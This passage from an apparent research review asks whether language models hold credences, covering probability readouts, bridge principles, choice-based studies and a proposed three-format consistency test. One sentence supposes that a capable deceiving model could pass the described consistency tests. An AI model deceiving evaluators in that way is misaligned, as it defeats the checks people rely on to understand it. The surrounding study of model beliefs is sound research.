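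Keeling and Street leave open whether models have credences, or degrees of confidence. The most promising argument for credences is that they would explain some of what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes can detect whether a model is processing a true or a false statement, but this doesn't show that the model has a belief about the statement, let alone a degree of confidence in it.

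Keeling and Street also examine whether each readout would reveal a model's credences, assuming it has them. A single written number can't do so directly, because the model draws it at random from several that it could have written. Averaging over many calls deals with the randomness, but the spread of the answers depends on the temperature and on how the software samples tokens. They accept that a tester could avoid these distortions by sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, but they find no reason to think that the resulting frequencies match the model's credences.

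Inferring a model's credence in a statement from its token probabilities requires a rule that converts the probability of a piece of text into a credence. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and consider three. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to possible answers to a yes-or-no question: "Yes" 50%, "Sure" 10%, "No" 25%, "Probably" 10% and "triangle" 5%.

| Bridge principle | Credence | Problem |
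|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 50% | ignores "Sure", which means the same |
| Total for "Yes" and its synonyms | 60% | counts "triangle" against the statement |
| That total, divided by the total for all forms of "Yes" and "No" | 71% | ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude |

A better rule would need to include "Probably", but it is unclear how to combine a 10% token probability with a word that itself expresses a probability. Any such rule also gives different credences when the question is reworded from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?".

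These objections justify caution about relying on any one readout, and the last applies equally to written answers. They are weaker when several methods agree. A thermometer can be useful before anyone can explain why it works, if it agrees with other thermometers and predicts when water will freeze. Keeling and Street would answer that the methods for language models are not independent, since temperature and sampling affect all of them. Evidence from a model's choices would help more, because credences are supposed to explain choices.

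### Whether stated probabilities predict bets and choices

Smolin and Wilder have come closest to a full test across formats. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, they asked in separate prompts for one numerical probability, two likelihood ratings on five-point scales and 13 decisions, such as whether to vote a player out.

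Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one version, the model had to act if the probability was above 20%. In another, a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm. The third was a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three have the same threshold. The bet, for example, has a positive expected value only when 4p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p is above 20%.

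Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single hidden number. They fitted a curve from that number to each kind of answer, then inferred the number from some answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves to two of the decision framings and tested them on the third. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

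In the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% as much predictive power as all the other answers combined. It predicted weaker models' behavior much less well. Those models' probability thresholds for acting also changed with the framing and were often higher when the prompt described a bet. These framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

The results for weaker models suggest that different framings elicit the same underlying belief on different scales, as the stored-distribution interpretation predicts. But it is easier for formats to rank cases correctly than to produce the same number. The main analysis uses a separate curve for each kind of answer, so a format that inflated every probability by the same rule would still count as predictable. The study also covers only events that either happen or don't, for which a single probability fully describes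 a belief. Describing a belief about an unknown height takes a whole distribution, so formats could disagree in many more ways.

Another of their experiments favours the view that models construct beliefs as they answer. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases per setting five times, and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. They still had some predictive value when the reasoning differed, so the models did not start from nothing each time. The evidence fits a mixture, in which training gives a model a rough opinion and its reasoning in each call moves that opinion up or down.

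Yamin and colleagues tested the link between beliefs and choices more strictly. GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave the probability that a patient had a condition, then in a separate call chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, the choice should add none. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but diagnoses only one group. If that group has the condition more often, the model's choices reflected information that its stated probabilities left out.

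All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues describe this as models knowing more than they say. But rounding would have the same effect. If a model rounds both 26% and 34% to 30% and diagnoses only the patients at 34%, its choices will add information to its stated probabilities even though both come from the same belief.

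A weaker test is whether models choose a diagnosis more often as its stated probability rises. Only Llama clearly failed it, on one of the four tasks. Passing both this test and the test of extra information would show only that a model behaves like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief. An agent that reported random probabilities and chose at random would pass the test of extra information, and a sufficiently capable deceiver could pass both.

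Small models do worse, as *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* found when it tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on decisions with stated costs. In one case, giving a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1% (100 divided by 1,100). The models made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when they were given the costs, even though the evidence about the student was the same.

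Models can also state useful probabilities and then fail to act on them. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when penalties were high, and would have lost much less by applying a simple cut-off to their own stated confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' confidence did not align with their actions.

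This seems to conflict with Kumaran, who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer or abstain. Both findings can be true if a model withholds the answers it is least sure of but withholds too few. Its confidence would then predict which answers it withholds, but its cutoff for withholding would be wrong, much as it was for the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study.

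### Agreement without a stored belief

Answers in different formats can agree even if the model had no distribution before the question. When asked about a building's height, a reasoning model might write "roughly normal, median 300 m, standard deviation 50 m" in its working, then calculate a 90% interval of 218 to 382 m and a 16% chance of more than 350 m. Asking in separate calls prevents the model from copying an earlier answer, but it can still write the same median and standard deviation each time. The agreement would show that the model reliably reaches the same distribution, which could come from knowledge of the building or from a habit of using round numbers.

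In the extreme case, a model that assumed the same default curve for every building would be coherent in every format but as uninformative as a forecaster that always says 50%. Tests of consistency therefore need to cover many quantities and check that the fitted distributions differ between them in ways that reflect what is known about each.

Training can also produce agreement directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* took each small model's own probability, calculated the best action for it, and trained the model to give both. The models became much more coherent, including in subject areas and framings absent from training. They had learned how to get from a probability to an action. Similar training could presumably teach a model to convert quantiles into threshold probabilities. The resulting consistency would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model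 had those beliefs before training.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the model's behaviour. Agreement between formats is part of coherence. The model that treats every building alike would meet the criterion of coherence but not accuracy, while models that keep answering despite low confidence do poorly on use.

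### A test with three formats

The interpretations could be separated by asking about the same quantities in three formats, fitting a distribution to two of them and predicting the third. No published study appears to have done this for numerical quantities. One version would work as follows:

1. Choose 200 quantities whose values the model is unlikely to have memorised.
2. Ask for three quantiles, the chances of exceeding three thresholds, and the chances of lying in three intervals. Put each question in a separate call, in five wordings, with four repetitions of each. This takes 36,000 short calls.
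3. For each quantity, average the answers to each question and fit a distribution to two of the formats. The fit should allow lopsided shapes, so that a wrong assumption about shape doesn't look like inconsistency.
4. Predict the answers in the remaining format, then repeat with each format left out in turn.
5. Using half of the quantities, learn one correction for each format. Apply it unchanged to the other half.

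A tester can judge how accurate a prediction is by comparing it with two others. The first predicts a format's answers in some wordings from its answers in the others, which shows how much error comes from noise alone. The second uses a distribution fitted to similar quantities, such as the same measurement for other buildings. If this second prediction is as accurate as the one being tested, the model may be using the same default for everything.

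Suppose a model's quantiles and threshold probabilities for a building's height both fit a normal distribution with a median of 300 m and a standard deviation of 50 m. The predicted chance of a height between 250 and 350 m is then 68%. If the model gives 80%, the formats disagree by 12 percentage points. It matters whether this error is systematic, because if interval probabilities are too high in the same way for most quantities, a correction fitted to some quantities will remove most of the error for others.

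Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. The tester can ask for lower and upper probabilities in further calls. The tester can also place the reasoning a model wrote for one format before a question in another, to see whether the answer follows the reasoning or the format. Finally, the tester can offer the model a choice between a prize if the building is taller than 350 m and a 20% chance of the same prize. Varying that chance until the model's choice changes gives a probability from choices alone, and the model's attitude to risk should not matter because the prizes are identical.

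| Interpretation | Expected result for the third format | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One stored distribution | predictable after one correction per format | choices fit the same distribution |
| Constructed belief | hard to predict from separate calls, even after correction | formats agree much better when they share reasoning |
| Imprecise belief | no single distribution fits, but answers stay within the stated ranges | disagreement is larger where ranges are wider |
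| No justified attribution | compatible with any result | needs evidence about what causes the answers |

The results could also show both a regular distortion in one format and an effect of reasoning in all of them. Lei and Cooper's finding that predictions changed when a model gave them all in one response suggests that at least some of the effect comes from the procedure. The sizes of the remaining errors would show how much each explanation contributes. Potash's method of separating persistent incoherence from rewording noise would also work here, since each question has several wordings.

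Even a clear success would not show whether the model stores a distribution or rebuilds the same one in every call, since both would produce the same answers. Running the test without written reasoning would help by preventing the model from writing down a curve and calculating from it, but the model could still construct one internally.

Answering the mentalist question requires examining the model's internals. Probes can already recover quantiles of a model's own numerical answers from its activations. A researcher could also change the activations to correspond to a higher median, then check whether the model's quantiles, threshold probabilities, interval probabilities and choices all shift accordingly. If only the quantiles shifted, the researcher would have found something specific to that format. If all the answers shifted consistently, it would be much harder to argue that no common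 belief underlies them.
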